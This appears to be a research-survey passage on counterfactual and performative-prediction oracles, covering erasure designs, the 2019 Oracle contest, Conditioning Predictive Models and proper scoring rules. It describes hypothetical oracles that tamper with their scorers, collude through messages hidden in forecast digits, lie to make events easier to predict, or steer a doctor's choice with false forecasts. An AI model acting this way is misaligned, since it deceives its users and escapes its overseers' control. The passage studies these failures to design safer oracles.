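Christiano asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward, or whether a program that predicts the next item in a sequence would do. Armstrong (2019) answered in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that such a program is enough. It receives a history of past observations and predicts the next one. Sometimes the system erases the prediction and adds a mark to the history to record this. The program's task is always to predict what would come next if the history ended with that mark.

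This works only if the mark completely cuts off the prediction's influence. Given the history and the mark, the probability of each possible observation must not depend on what the program predicted. Armstrong argues that the result is easier to interpret than an ordinary self-confirming prediction, which could be almost anything unless people understand the world very well. The counterfactual answer is what would have happened if nobody had seen it.

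Armstrong also suggests comparing predictions made with and without the mark. For the company with an unread profit of 6, the prediction with the mark is 6, while a self-confirming prediction without it is 10.5. The gap of 4.5 shows operators that the announcement could change the result substantially. But the unmarked prediction comes from the kind of predictor the design was meant to avoid, so it would be safer to have a program compare the two numbers and show people only whether the gap is large.

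*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moves the erasures into the oracle's own planning. The system learns a model of the real world, then builds a second, deliberately different model to plan in. The oracle's only action is to display text on a screen. In the planning model, people see a blank screen whatever the oracle writes. The oracle picks the text that best predicts what happens after the blank screen, and displays that text in the real world.

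This version can answer every question, but it may have no data on how people react to a blank screen, because they never see one. Holtman treats Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures as a form of exploration that supplies the missing data. He also suggests substituting data from days when people asked about something unrelated. For example, if people asked about rainfall last Tuesday, they learned nothing about the company's profit from the answer, so for a question about profit, that day can stand in for a day with a blank screen.

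A similar problem arises in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI that explains and predicts the world without acting on it. Users could ask how likely an event is, given that the system immediately deletes its answer. But if that condition contradicts everything in the training data, the probability is undefined, and any number could appear valid. The paper suggests having a second copy of the system check whether showing people the first copy's answer might cause harm. Actually erasing some answers would avoid the undefined probability, because the condition would then sometimes be true.

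### Whether the oracle can influence its scorer

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's design in machine-learning terms. An erasure means that the system has selected the current question for training. Dai originally thought that the oracle could not cheat if the true result came from an independent source and a simple program measured its distance from the forecast.

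Alex Turner objected in the comments that the scorer is also a physical machine. An oracle that can break out of a box might also be able to tamper with the memory that holds its score. Making the scorer very hard to attack has the same problem as making a very strong box, because the system inside is still looking for a way out. Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller when the forecast sat untouched in memory and the calculation was simple.

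Christiano thought the answer depended on what training produces. He did not expect gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a network's numbers to improve its scores, to favour tampering. But the finished network might pursue a different goal than its designers intended. As with BoMAI's two models of its reward, experience may not determine which goal the network learns. Dai noted that, unless tampering occurred, a network trying to match the true profit would behave the same in training as one trying to make the scoring machine report a small error.

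Dai then realised that even a network trying to match the true profit could cheat by getting out of the box and changing the profit. A safe oracle would have to treat the profit as beyond its influence even if it found a way to change it. He called such an oracle "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and was unsure whether training could produce it. He added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind about the scorer.

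The oracle might also act to improve its results in future episodes. One commenter imagined a training method that scrambles a network when it fails and leaves it unchanged when it succeeds. Run for long enough, this method favours networks that make their own future tasks easier. Dai answered that gradient descent should discourage any behaviour that sacrifices the current score for later ones, and the commenter eventually agreed that the argument did not seem to apply to common training methods. Another participant still thought that a network might optimise for later episodes simply because training finds such networks more easily.

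Dai thought Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong or misleading to call their designs "both safe and useful". He pointed out that an oracle forecasting human behaviour might rely on an approximate model of a person, and that the model's values might not be human. An accurate scorer would not necessarily detect this, because the model might predict well in every scored case.

### Asking again after an erasure

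An investor whose answer is erased will be tempted to ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because the first oracle can foresee it, and would be scored on what happens after people have read the second oracle's forecast.

In the example of the 26 companies, suppose the second oracle forecasts the unread profit of 6 and people read it. The company then earns 7.8, so the first oracle scores best by forecasting 7.8. If the investor keeps asking identical oracles until one answer is shown, each oracle has to predict the profit after people read a forecast like its own, and the best forecast rises to 10.5. The operators again get a self-consistent prediction, even though the system has never scored a forecast that anyone read. Holtman's version has the same problem if people in the planning world consult another oracle whenever they see a blank screen.

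A reader asked Armstrong why the oracle could not also assume that nobody would read its future answers, so that people could ask again. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be describing a very unlikely world, full of frustrated people whose questions kept disappearing. If erasures are independent and happen 1% of the time, three in a row happen once in a million attempts. He preferred to limit repeated questions.

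The rule is easy to enforce in one laboratory. It is much harder to enforce if rival banks use separate oracles to forecast the same market, because when one bank erases its forecast unread, the others can still read and act on theirs.

### Coordination without communication

Armstrong concedes in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* that two counterfactual oracles could defeat the design through "acausal trade". In such a trade, agents that cannot communicate help each other because each predicts that the other, reasoning in the same way, will do the same.

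Suppose one oracle forecasts wheat prices and another forecasts rainfall, and each hides the design of a hostile AI in the last digits of its forecast. If an erasure hides the wheat forecast but people read the rainfall forecast, somebody may build the AI whose design it contains. That AI then takes over the wheat market and makes the hidden forecast come true. In return, if the rainfall forecast is hidden and people read the wheat forecast, somebody may build the wheat oracle's AI, which makes the rainfall forecast come true.

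The erasures make this deal attractive. Each oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its own forecast. If erasures are independent and happen 1% of the time, people read the other oracle's forecast on 99% of those occasions. Suppose an honest forecast scores 0.80 on average, hiding the message lowers the score by 0.01, and the hostile AI can guarantee a score of 1. If both oracles are honest, each has an expected score of 0.80. If both hide messages, and the messages always work, each has an expected score of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.79, or about 0.998.

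An oracle that considered only what its own answer causes would refuse to start such a deal, because its hidden message cannot cause the other oracle to cooperate. Two such oracles would both stay honest. But Armstrong points out that other people may build oracles that reason differently. Suppose the rainfall oracle has committed to sending its message, and the resulting AI will reward the wheat oracle only if it finds a matching message in the hidden forecast. The wheat oracle then gains by including one, even if it considers only what its own answer causes.

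Armstrong later proposed an oracle that begins by assuming it will give some fixed, harmless answer. It predicts how other oracles would respond to that answer, then gives the best forecast for the resulting situation. An oracle seeking a deal would gain nothing by cooperating, so it would answer honestly. The method can fail if the other oracle sends its message regardless, or convincingly pretends that it will.

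A commenter observed that running only one oracle may not help, because it might not know that it is the only one. Other participants noted that the message has to fit in the answer and produce a powerful AI before the forecast period ends. A temperature forecast between −20 and 40 degrees, rounded to a tenth of a degree, has about 600 possible values and carries only about 9 bits. Rounding would therefore make the deal much harder, but it would give up the unlimited answers that distinguish this design from an oracle that picks from a short list.

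Another commenter argued that the failure could occur without deliberate bargaining. If each oracle simulates a world in which only it is absent, that world still contains the other oracle, and its future may include an AI that the other oracle's forecast brought about. The commenter proposed that each oracle delete the output of every similar predictor in its simulation, but someone would then have to define which computations count as similar.

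A hostile AI that appears later could take the second oracle's role. Dai warned that an oracle might foresee such an AI seizing control of the oracle's reward, and give answers that benefit that AI. Armstrong considered a version in which the later AI rewards an oracle for helping to bring hostile AI into existence sooner. A chain of oracles with overlapping forecast periods could pass the same offer back to an earlier date.

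His replies restrict how people use oracles. Each oracle could answer as if erasures had hidden the forecasts of all other oracles in the same period, provided somebody could list those oracles. Operators could limit forecasts to a few minutes ahead, leaving almost no time to build an AI and reward the oracle. A ban on forecasting from before a set date to after it would also break the chain, but every operator would have to respect it.

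## What to ask an oracle whose scored answers are never read

A counterfactual oracle has a reason to answer well only if a machine can score its answer after an erasure. This rules out much of what people would like to ask, such as how best to fight malaria. In 2019, Armstrong ran a $1,000 contest to find questions that would get useful information out of an oracle without increasing the risk.

*Contest* invited questions for both the counterfactual oracle and the low-bandwidth oracle. After reading some early entries, Armstrong added that each had to state how long an episode would last and how the operators would calculate the reward by its end. Many entries did not do this. One contestant wanted to ask "What is good?" A reader replied that the oracle would need some way to find out how well it had answered, so people would have to define "good" first.

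Armstrong announced the awards in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*

| Prize | Winner | What it rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| $350, counterfactual oracle | Wei Dai | Predicting what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves |
| $350, low-bandwidth oracle (shared) | Wei Dai and William_S | Finding evidence of serious crime; choosing which criticism of a plan to pursue |
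| $150 | cousin_it | Spotting a danger in oracles with overlapping forecast periods |
| $50 | Evan Hubinger | Using an oracle to help the people who produce its training answers |
| $50 | Paul Christiano | Criticising Hubinger's idea |
| $25 | Gurkenglas | Using oracles to see how predictable history was |
| $25 | romeostevensit | A thorough outline of the issues around oracles |

In a comment on Armstrong's reminder post, *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* (2019), Dai had suggested that future contests reserve some money for people who point out flaws. Armstrong came close to doing so here, giving cousin_it and Christiano $200 of the $300 he had set aside for ideas that did not win.

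The two low-bandwidth winners ask the oracle where people should look. In Dai's entry, the oracle names a location and a place to search there, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators search more intrusively if they find enough evidence, and the reward depends on how serious the crime is. In William_S's entry, people list possible criticisms of a plan for building a safe AI, and the oracle picks one. They spend equal time on its pick and on a random one, and reward the oracle if its pick proves more useful.

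The questions that work for the counterfactual oracle are about outcomes that reading its answer cannot affect, outcomes that somebody will measure anyway, and work that people would have done without the oracle.

### Outcomes that reading cannot affect

An earthquake happens whether or not anybody has read a forecast of it. One contestant proposed asking whether a quake above a certain size would strike a certain area within a set time. The entry was for a low-bandwidth oracle, but the question also works with erasures. The operators choose a threshold, p. Answering "no" earns 0. Answering "yes" earns 1/p − 1 if the quake comes and −1 if it does not. If the oracle believes that the chance is q, the expected reward for "yes" is

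q(1/p − 1) − (1 − q) = q/p − 1,

which is positive only if q is greater than p. With p = 0.1, a correct warning earns 9 and a false alarm costs 1, so the oracle warns whenever it puts the chance above 10%. If an erasure occurs, a program checks the seismometer records when the period ends. Otherwise the city learns whether the chance is above 10%. This remains true after people have read it, because the ground does not respond to forecasts.

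A reader can't influence past events either. Another contestant imagined that researchers had treated 100 mice for cancer five years ago and recorded how long each one lived. The oracle must write a program that estimates a mouse's lifespan from a plain description of the animal, its cancer and its treatment. If an erasure occurs, an automatic checker runs the program on the 100 cases and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the researchers get the program and can try it on new treatments.

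The checker also rewards short programs, to stop the oracle from submitting a copy of itself, but a short program may still be useless. If the oracle had access to the recorded lifespans, its program could list them in about 125 bytes, at ten bits per mouse, with a little more code to recognise each description. That program would score perfectly without modelling cancer. To prevent this, the operators would have to keep the records from the oracle or test its program on other mice.

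Asking another oracle after an erasure does less damage with these questions, because a second forecast cannot affect an earthquake or the lifespan of a mouse that died five years ago.

### Outcomes that somebody will measure anyway

In 2016 Ireland convened a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people to discuss abortion and other subjects. A contestant gave the example of asking an oracle in 2015 how the members would vote. The assembly was going to vote and publish the result anyway, so scoring the forecast would have taken little extra work. If an erasure occurred, a program would compare the hidden forecast with the published count and deduct a point for every vote it had wrong. Without an erasure, politicians would learn how the assembly would vote if nobody had seen a forecast, but not how it would vote after newspapers had printed one.

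The scoring rule in this entry can hide the oracle's uncertainty. Suppose the oracle assigns a 60% chance to 70 members voting yes and a 40% chance to only 30 doing so. Forecasting 70 loses 16 points on average, while forecasting the mean, 54, loses 19.2. The oracle therefore answers 70, and politicians learn nothing about the large chance of the opposite result. Asking for a probability for each possible count, and scoring the answer with a proper scoring rule, would reveal both possibilities.

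Other contestants suggested taking questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, or asking for yes-or-no forecasts of political events. One of them had taken part in a forecasting tournament and warned that an accurate answer to the wrong question is of little use. Forecasters in the tournament had given a peace treaty a low probability because they did not expect lasting peace. The two countries signed one, and it collapsed two days later. An oracle would have scored well by predicting the signing, though the people asking presumably wanted to know whether peace would last. If the question were whether a country would be "safe", the oracle would have to predict how the judges would interpret the word.

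### Work that people would have done

Some contestants deliberately set out to predict people's conclusions. One of Dai's entries asks for the posts that will be rated most highly on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI safe. Suppose the operators ask for the ten best posts of the next three months. If an erasure occurs, the researchers write their posts as usual, and after three months a program measures how closely the hidden prediction resembles the ten posts that readers rated highest. If no erasure occurs, the researchers can immediately read a good guess at their next three months of work and start from there.

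Armstrong thought the best counterfactual entries were of this kind. They use a forecaster to produce research, although the scorer has no way to measure its quality. The quality comes from the people who do the research and rate it when nobody has read the oracle's version. Dai considered the method safe because it shows researchers text similar to what they would have written themselves.

Operators can also commission work that nobody was going to do, so that the oracle has something to predict. When one reader wondered how an oracle might explain the importance of coffee to the American economy, another suggested having an expert write an essay on it after each erasure. If the expert charges £2,000 and erasures happen 1% of the time, the average cost is £20 per question. But the operators must pay the expert every time an erasure occurs, because otherwise there would be no essay for the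 oracle to predict.

The same arithmetic applies to time. One contestant wanted to know what he would conclude about a problem after thinking about it for ten years. If 100 people asked this, on average 99 would get their conclusions at once and one would have to do the ten years of thinking. The first score would also take ten years to arrive.

Comparing texts by machine is harder than comparing numbers. Dai noted that if the comparison program were a machine-learning model, the oracle might write text that exploited the model's weaknesses, and operators might need a simpler measure. Counting shared words would be harder to exploit, but it would reward the right vocabulary more than the right argument.

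An oracle that predicts an expert's essay can only be about as good as the expert. In his entry, Hubinger tried to raise this limit by letting the person who answers after an erasure ask the oracle smaller questions, such as how many Americans work in coffee shops. The oracle learns to match a person who has its help, so its answers should improve, and better answers give that person more help. AI researchers call this approach iterated amplification and distillation.

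The problem is that people now read some of the oracle's answers during an erasure. Dai asked whether the oracle might answer a smaller question in a way that made the final essay easier to predict. Another commenter described an extreme case, an answer that persuades its reader to give the same answer, which would get a perfect score wherever a person had consulted the oracle. Hubinger considered giving a reward only if erasures had also hidden the answers to all the smaller questions. But if each question led to ten others, five times over, people would have to answer the 100,000 lowest-level questions themselves. Dai objected that they would run out of resources, and Hubinger agreed.

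### What the unread world leaves out

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if the operators test the treatment when an erasure occurs. If erasures occur 1% of the time, a £5 million trial adds £50,000 to the average cost of a question. Running the trial also means giving patients a drug while an answer that might warn against it remains unread.

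Choosing among many options is harder still. For the foundation with a million possible projects, Armstrong suggested that after an erasure it fund two random projects and compare them a year later. The foundation would ask the oracle which project most consistently beats the others. If it could score the answer only when the random pair included the project the oracle had named, it could do so after two in a million erasures. With erasures 1% of the time, that is one scored answer per 50 million questions. The foundation would first need to shorten its list considerably.

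Warnings, by contrast, suit this kind of oracle because a warning is supposed to describe what happens if nobody is warned. Another entry asks the oracle to predict crimes and scores it against a database of those that occurred. If police read the forecast and prevent a burglary, the oracle isn't penalized, since its forecast concerned a world without the extra patrol. A design that scored forecasts after people had read them would count every prevented burglary as an error. However, the forecast still doesn't tell police where the burglar will go when he sees them.

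Users could ask again after changing their plans. In one entry, the oracle predicts the transcript of a political debate, the candidate uses it to prepare, and the oracle predicts the debate again. This repeats until the candidate consistently wins or an erasure occurs. If each round has a 1% chance of erasure, 20 rounds have about an 18% chance of being interrupted.

The most serious disasters may be missing from the forecasts. If an attack destroys the scoring machine, the oracle gets no score from which to learn to predict such attacks. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack that destroys the scorer, a 5% chance of one that fails and an 85% chance of no attack. The oracle is scored only in the last two cases, so it learns to put the chance of an attack at 5/90, or about 6%, when the true figure is 15%. The contestant who proposed predicting crime concluded that operators could still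 use a forecast of a failed attack as a warning, if they remembered that the attack might well succeed.

Forecasts of future text are also risky because another AI may write the text. cousin_it proposed asking an oracle to predict a message that people would write if its answer were erased. They would wait a week, then write the most useful message they could have sent to their earlier selves, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters. But if a hostile AI has taken over by the end of the week, it will write the message, and an accurate oracle will deliver it a week early. cousin_it won $150 for identifying the danger that several oracles could relay such messages over much longer periods.

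The discussion produced a partial remedy in which operators would stop using oracles for N days after an erasure of an N-day forecast, and cheap insurance would compensate their customers. This prevents a hostile AI from relaying its influence back in time through a chain of forecasts, but it could still exert influence through a single one.

Another entry would let people see only a statistic, with random noise added, about the messages an oracle considers likely. Suppose the oracle produces 100 possible messages, and hostile AIs wrote ten of them. If replacing one message can raise the probability of any published result by at most 1%, replacing all ten can raise it by at most about 10.5% (1.01¹⁰). People might safely learn roughly how many messages sound alarmed, but they could not read any of the messages. A participant noted that this would rule out most of the uses that made these oracles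 attractive.

Even text by well-meaning people can do harm. Suppose an oracle predicts next year's papers in virology, and one of them will describe how to make a virus more contagious. The oracle gains nothing from an epidemic, but leaving the paper out would lower its score. The oracle's readers would have the method months early, before anyone had worked on a defence.

### Asking a language model to predict people

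Hubinger later returned to the prediction of human work with Jermyn and other colleagues. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) supposes that a large language model is best understood as a predictor of the text that its developers collect from the world, but accepts that such a model could instead be a loose collection of rules of thumb or even a deceptive agent. If the supposition is right, a prompt is evidence that a certain text exists, and the model infers what sort of world would contain that text and what would come next. To get good research, the user describes circumstances in which people would have written it.

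Hubinger and colleagues' own trials show how much the description matters. When they gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they labelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. The label changed what kind of document the model predicted, but they admit this did not show that the model was making its best attempt at a solution.

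Hubinger and colleagues also asked whether a model would really predict the future if someone requested an article from 2050. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper excerpts to be fake when they were dated after 2022 but accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. However, it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and then accepted it when the date was changed to 2100, and it also accepted snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues drew only the weak conclusion that the model treated text about the future as fiction, and much stronger models may behave differently. The researchers suggest training on documents in date order, so that a model always predicts later text from earlier text, or attaching a date and web address to every document.

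The greatest danger they discuss is that the model will predict an AI author. The same early version of GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI that ended by crediting "an AI writer". Its later training may have made this more likely, but the problem should grow as AI improves. An exceptionally strong game of chess must have come from exceptional people in 1990, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a machine. After OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, a model would have similar grounds to expect that an AI wrote an unusually strong proof.

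Asking for something very unlikely makes this worse. Let h be the probability the model gives to people producing the requested text, and a the probability that a hostile superintelligence already exists. Hubinger and colleagues assume that such an AI could arrange for the text to appear. The chance that the model is then predicting the AI's writing is

a / (a + h).

Suppose a is one in 1,000. If the user requests a modest result that people had a one in ten chance of producing, the probability of a hostile author is about 1%. If the user requests a complete solution within a year, and people had only a one in 10,000 chance of finding it, the probability rises to about 91%. This matters even if the model is not superintelligent, because a mediocre imitation of a manipulative AI could still mislead people.

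Hubinger and colleagues consider describing a world in which AI has made less progress, perhaps because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. One of their examples is a nuclear war that leaves some safety researchers alive to continue their work. People in the real world could then use any solution the predicted researchers find. However, a hostile AI might still have existed before the disaster, and including a disaster makes the described world less likely.

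Another approach is to ask for less, such as a prediction of one researcher's work over a long run of good days. This would be useful for designing experiments and criticising arguments, and would require nothing implausible. Users could run many such requests in parallel, but if each answer independently has a one in 1,000 chance of imitating a hostile AI, they should expect about one such imitation per 1,000 requests. Feeding each result into the next request would be more dangerous, because a year of research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI.

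Asking only about worlds without hostile AI would not stop people from misusing the answers. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a government could ask for weapon designs from a world where a global war had prevented advanced AI, or that terrorists could ask for the virus from a world where a pandemic had prevented it.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider describing an erasure in the prompt. People would commit to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator produced a certain number, then ask the model to predict a world in which that number had come up. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle earns its reward from erasures that really occur, but here the erasure is only described in the prompt. The model might infer that a hostile AI had tampered with the generator. Other AI systems in the predicted world might also forecast what the model would have output, and people might act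 on those forecasts. For these reasons Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about the method, and think users would probably have to describe a world with no powerful AI systems.

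## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads. Central banks and opinion pollsters, by contrast, publish their forecasts, and people act on them before anyone learns how accurate they were. Researchers call a prediction performative if announcing it changes the chance of what it predicts. For example, a forecast of high inflation may lead people to spend their savings before prices rise, which pushes prices up.

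In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) traces the debate to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a prediction can make it false. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used theorems from topology to prove that a forecaster can influence events and still be right.

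For a yes-or-no event, at least one forecast is self-consistent, meaning that the announced probability equals the chance that results from announcing it, provided that this chance changes without jumps as the announced probability changes. On a graph of the resulting chance against the announced probability, the curve starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 1, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

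If the probability of an event jumps as the announced forecast changes, there may be no accurate forecast to announce. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid forecast that is wrong whatever probability is announced. If the announced chance of a wave is above 50%, the government orders social distancing and no wave comes. Otherwise, the government does nothing and the wave arrives.

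Perdomo proves that a forecaster who may randomise can make suitable forecasts despite such jumps, and that efficient algorithms can find them. But these forecasts may be useless. The Covid forecaster could announce 50% half the time, which brings a wave, and 51% the other half, which prevents one. Waves would then follow about half the forecasts, in line with the announced probabilities, but nobody would learn anything from them.

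### A false report that scores better

Suppose an oracle publishes the probability, p, that savers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank this month. A higher forecast frightens more savers, so the actual chance of a run is

0.2 + 0.5p.

The only self-consistent forecast is 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Now score the oracle by squared error, which is a proper scoring rule when forecasts have no influence. If c is the actual chance, the expected loss is

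(p − c)² + c(1 − c).

The first term is the penalty for a false report, and the second is the loss from the event's own uncertainty. Because the oracle can change c, it can reduce the second term too.

| Announced probability | Actual chance of a run | Loss from the false report | Loss from uncertainty | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
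| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The total simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p, so the oracle does best by announcing 0. Savers then read that there is no danger of a run, although one happens one time in five.

In this case the lie makes a run less likely. If the actual chance were 0.3 + 0.5p instead, the self-consistent forecast would be 0.6 and the loss would be 0.3 − 0.1p. The oracle would minimise its loss by announcing that a run was certain, which would raise the chance of one from 60% to 80%. The oracle scores best by making the event easier to predict, whether that helps or harms the savers.

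In the first example, even a slight lie improves the forecaster's score. Lowering the forecast from 0.40 to 0.39 adds 0.000025 to the loss for false reporting but takes 0.001025 off the loss from uncertainty. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that every strictly proper scoring rule rewards some misreporting for two kinds of event, unless the chance was 0, 0.5 or 1 to begin with. In the first kind, the chance moves towards the forecast, as in the bank example. In the second, a confident forecast pushes the chance back towards 0.5, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain.

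Chan proposes paying forecasters a flat fee and fining them when an audit exposes a false report. Forecasters then do best by reporting honestly. Adding the fine to the usual score instead is less effective. If the expected fine in the bank example were 5(p − 0.4)², the best report would be 0.39, and no finite multiple of (p − 0.4)² would make 0.4 the best report. Chan admits that it is unclear how anyone would fine an AI system. He also assumes that an audit is more likely to catch a report the further it is from the truth, so the auditors need some knowledge of the truth.

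An oracle will exploit its influence only if something selects its reports for how well they score after publication. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways this could happen unintentionally. A network might learn to search through possible reports for the one with the highest expected score. Developers or customers might keep whichever forecasting system had the best record. Or a model trained only on historical data might learn to pursue a good score, then become able to influence the outcome once people start using it.

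### How much a better scoring rule can help

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask whether a different rule would reward honesty, counting a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent. They prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is self-consistent but a different forecast scores higher. Such situations are also normal, because if the way forecasts influence events varies smoothly and at random, the best report is almost never self-consistent unless it assigns some outcome a probability of zero.

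For events with two outcomes, they can make the lie as small as they like. Let G(p) be the expected score for reporting p when p is the true chance. As with Armstrong and O'Rourke's scoring rules, the graph of G curves upwards. Let f(p) be the chance that results from announcing p, and let f′ be the rate at which that chance changes with the announcement. If the best report is neither 0 nor 1, it satisfies

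p − f(p) = f′ × G′ / G″,

where G′ is the slope of G and G″ measures how sharply it curves. The left side is the size of the lie. To keep it small, the designers need a graph that curves sharply compared with its slope. An exponential does this everywhere, since for G(p) = e^(Kp) the ratio G′/G″ is 1/K. With K = 50, the oracle in the bank example would announce 0.42, and the actual chance would be 0.41.

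The drawback is that the stakes become uneven. Under this rule, a small error near a probability of 2/3 is penalized over 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2. No employer would pay a human forecaster millions for accuracy on one question and a few cents on another, and an AI trained this way might never learn to forecast events whose probability is near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in any rule that guarantees such small lies, the stakes must vary by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted lie shrinks.

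With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error in the oracle's report below a certain minimum, which is roughly proportional to the oracle's influence when that influence is small. To see how large the errors might be in practice, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with five outcomes and found the report with the best squared-error score in 948 of them. On average, these reports differed from the resulting probabilities by the equivalent of moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another.

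A scoring rule can also favour one self-consistent forecast over another. In the paper's example of a bank run, savers react so strongly that 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. The exponential rule above gives the highest score near 0.9, so the oracle would score highest by announcing that a run is likely and causing one. The opposite rule, e^(−Kp), would favour the forecast near 0.1. The designers could choose the better rule if they knew in advance which outcome people would prefer.

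Oesterheld and colleagues find that changing the training works better than changing the rule. In their approach, the developers publish a forecast, record what happens, and then adjust the oracle to fit the results as if its forecast had not influenced them. This training never rewards the oracle for making events easier to predict. Starting from 0 in the first bank example, the forecasts would be 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching 0.4.

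This training does not use scores to choose between self-consistent forecasts, so the one it reaches can depend on the initial forecast. In the example with three self-consistent forecasts, starting at 0.59 would lead down to 0.1 and starting at 0.61 would lead up to 0.9, so what happens to the bank would depend on an arbitrary starting point.

Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the loss's first term, the penalty for a false report. The penalty would then be 0.04 for announcing 0 and zero for announcing 0.4. People can't observe this penalty directly, because they don't know the actual chance, but they can estimate it if at least two comparable events follow the same forecast. Suppose two similar banks each face a run with probability 0.2 + 0.5p. If the oracle announces 0 for both, the estimated penalty is 1 if both have a run and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

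The estimate needs repeated events, so it cannot score a forecast about a single bank. It also gives the same score to every self-consistent forecast. An oracle with three such forecasts would no longer gain by preferring one, but it would have no basis for choosing which to announce.

### When a forecast guides a choice

When a forecast affects events only because somebody uses it to make a decision, the oracle can forecast what would follow from each option. In the Covid example, it would predict that a wave is certain without social distancing and that there will be no wave with it. Both predictions stay true whatever the government does.

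But the oracle can still influence which option people choose, and so which of its forecasts they test. Hudson recounts a 2010 example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, adapted here to a doctor choosing between two drugs. Drug A cures a patient 50% of the time and drug B 25% of the time. The doctor asks the oracle for both probabilities and prescribes the drug with the higher one. If the oracle is honest, she prescribes A, and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.25. If it claims that A works only 20% of the time, she prescribes B, and nobody discovers the lie because nobody takes A. The oracle's forecast for B is correct, so its expected squared error falls to 0.1875.

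Othman and Sandholm proved that this conflict is unavoidable for a single oracle. If the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike guarantees that she gets the option she would really prefer.

She could sometimes prescribe a drug at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but this means occasionally giving patients a drug that she believes is bad. Alternatively, she could reward the oracle for cures, which would give it an incentive to steer her towards A. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a bonus for accuracy would make it state A's true chance as well, provided the bonus is too small to outweigh the difference between the drugs. But she would have to put a value on every outcome, including side effects. The oracle would also have an incentive to bring about whatever she rewarded, and a question-answering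 system was supposed to lack that kind of incentive.

Hudson uses two or more predictors and scores each one by how much better it does than the others. With two, the first predictor's reward is

(second predictor's loss) − (first predictor's loss).

The second predictor's reward is the negative of the first's, so the two always add up to zero. Making the event easier to predict no longer benefits a predictor, because it helps its rival by the same amount. With more than two predictors, each competes against the average of the others.

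Suppose the doctor uses the more optimistic of the two forecasts for each drug. If both predictors say 20% for A and 25% for B, she prescribes B and both get a reward of zero. Either could do better by forecasting A honestly. The doctor would then prescribe A, and the honest predictor would have an expected loss of 0.25 against the other's 0.34, for a gain of 0.09. A predictor that exaggerated by claiming a 90% success rate for B could get the doctor to prescribe it, but would lose about 0.42 to an honest rival.

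Hudson proves that a zero-sum scoring rule can ensure that the decision maker takes her preferred action and every predictor reports honestly on it. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no predictor can do better by changing only its own report. Among rules that treat all outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. A developer who trains several predictors in some other way should therefore not expect them to be honest.

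The guarantee covers only actions that someone takes. When the doctor prescribes A, the predictors can lie slightly about B without penalty. She can extend the guarantee to B by prescribing it occasionally. Unlike with a single oracle, she needs to randomise only among drugs she would be willing to use.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually chose the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the predictors learn from how their forecasts affected its choice. Ordinary predictors became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but after early progress their accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training,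 both accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving.

In another experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker's choice. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of the same model removed this behaviour faster and more completely than ending the reward for manipulation. Identical versions showed no such advantage. Hudson speculates that the differing forecasts helped because they led the decision maker to try more actions.

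The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities and that the predictors reach an equilibrium. The slightly different versions in the simulation relaxed the first assumption a little, but Hudson leaves the general case open. In reality, one predictor may know about a side effect that the other has missed, and the doctor cannot tell from their disagreement which is right.

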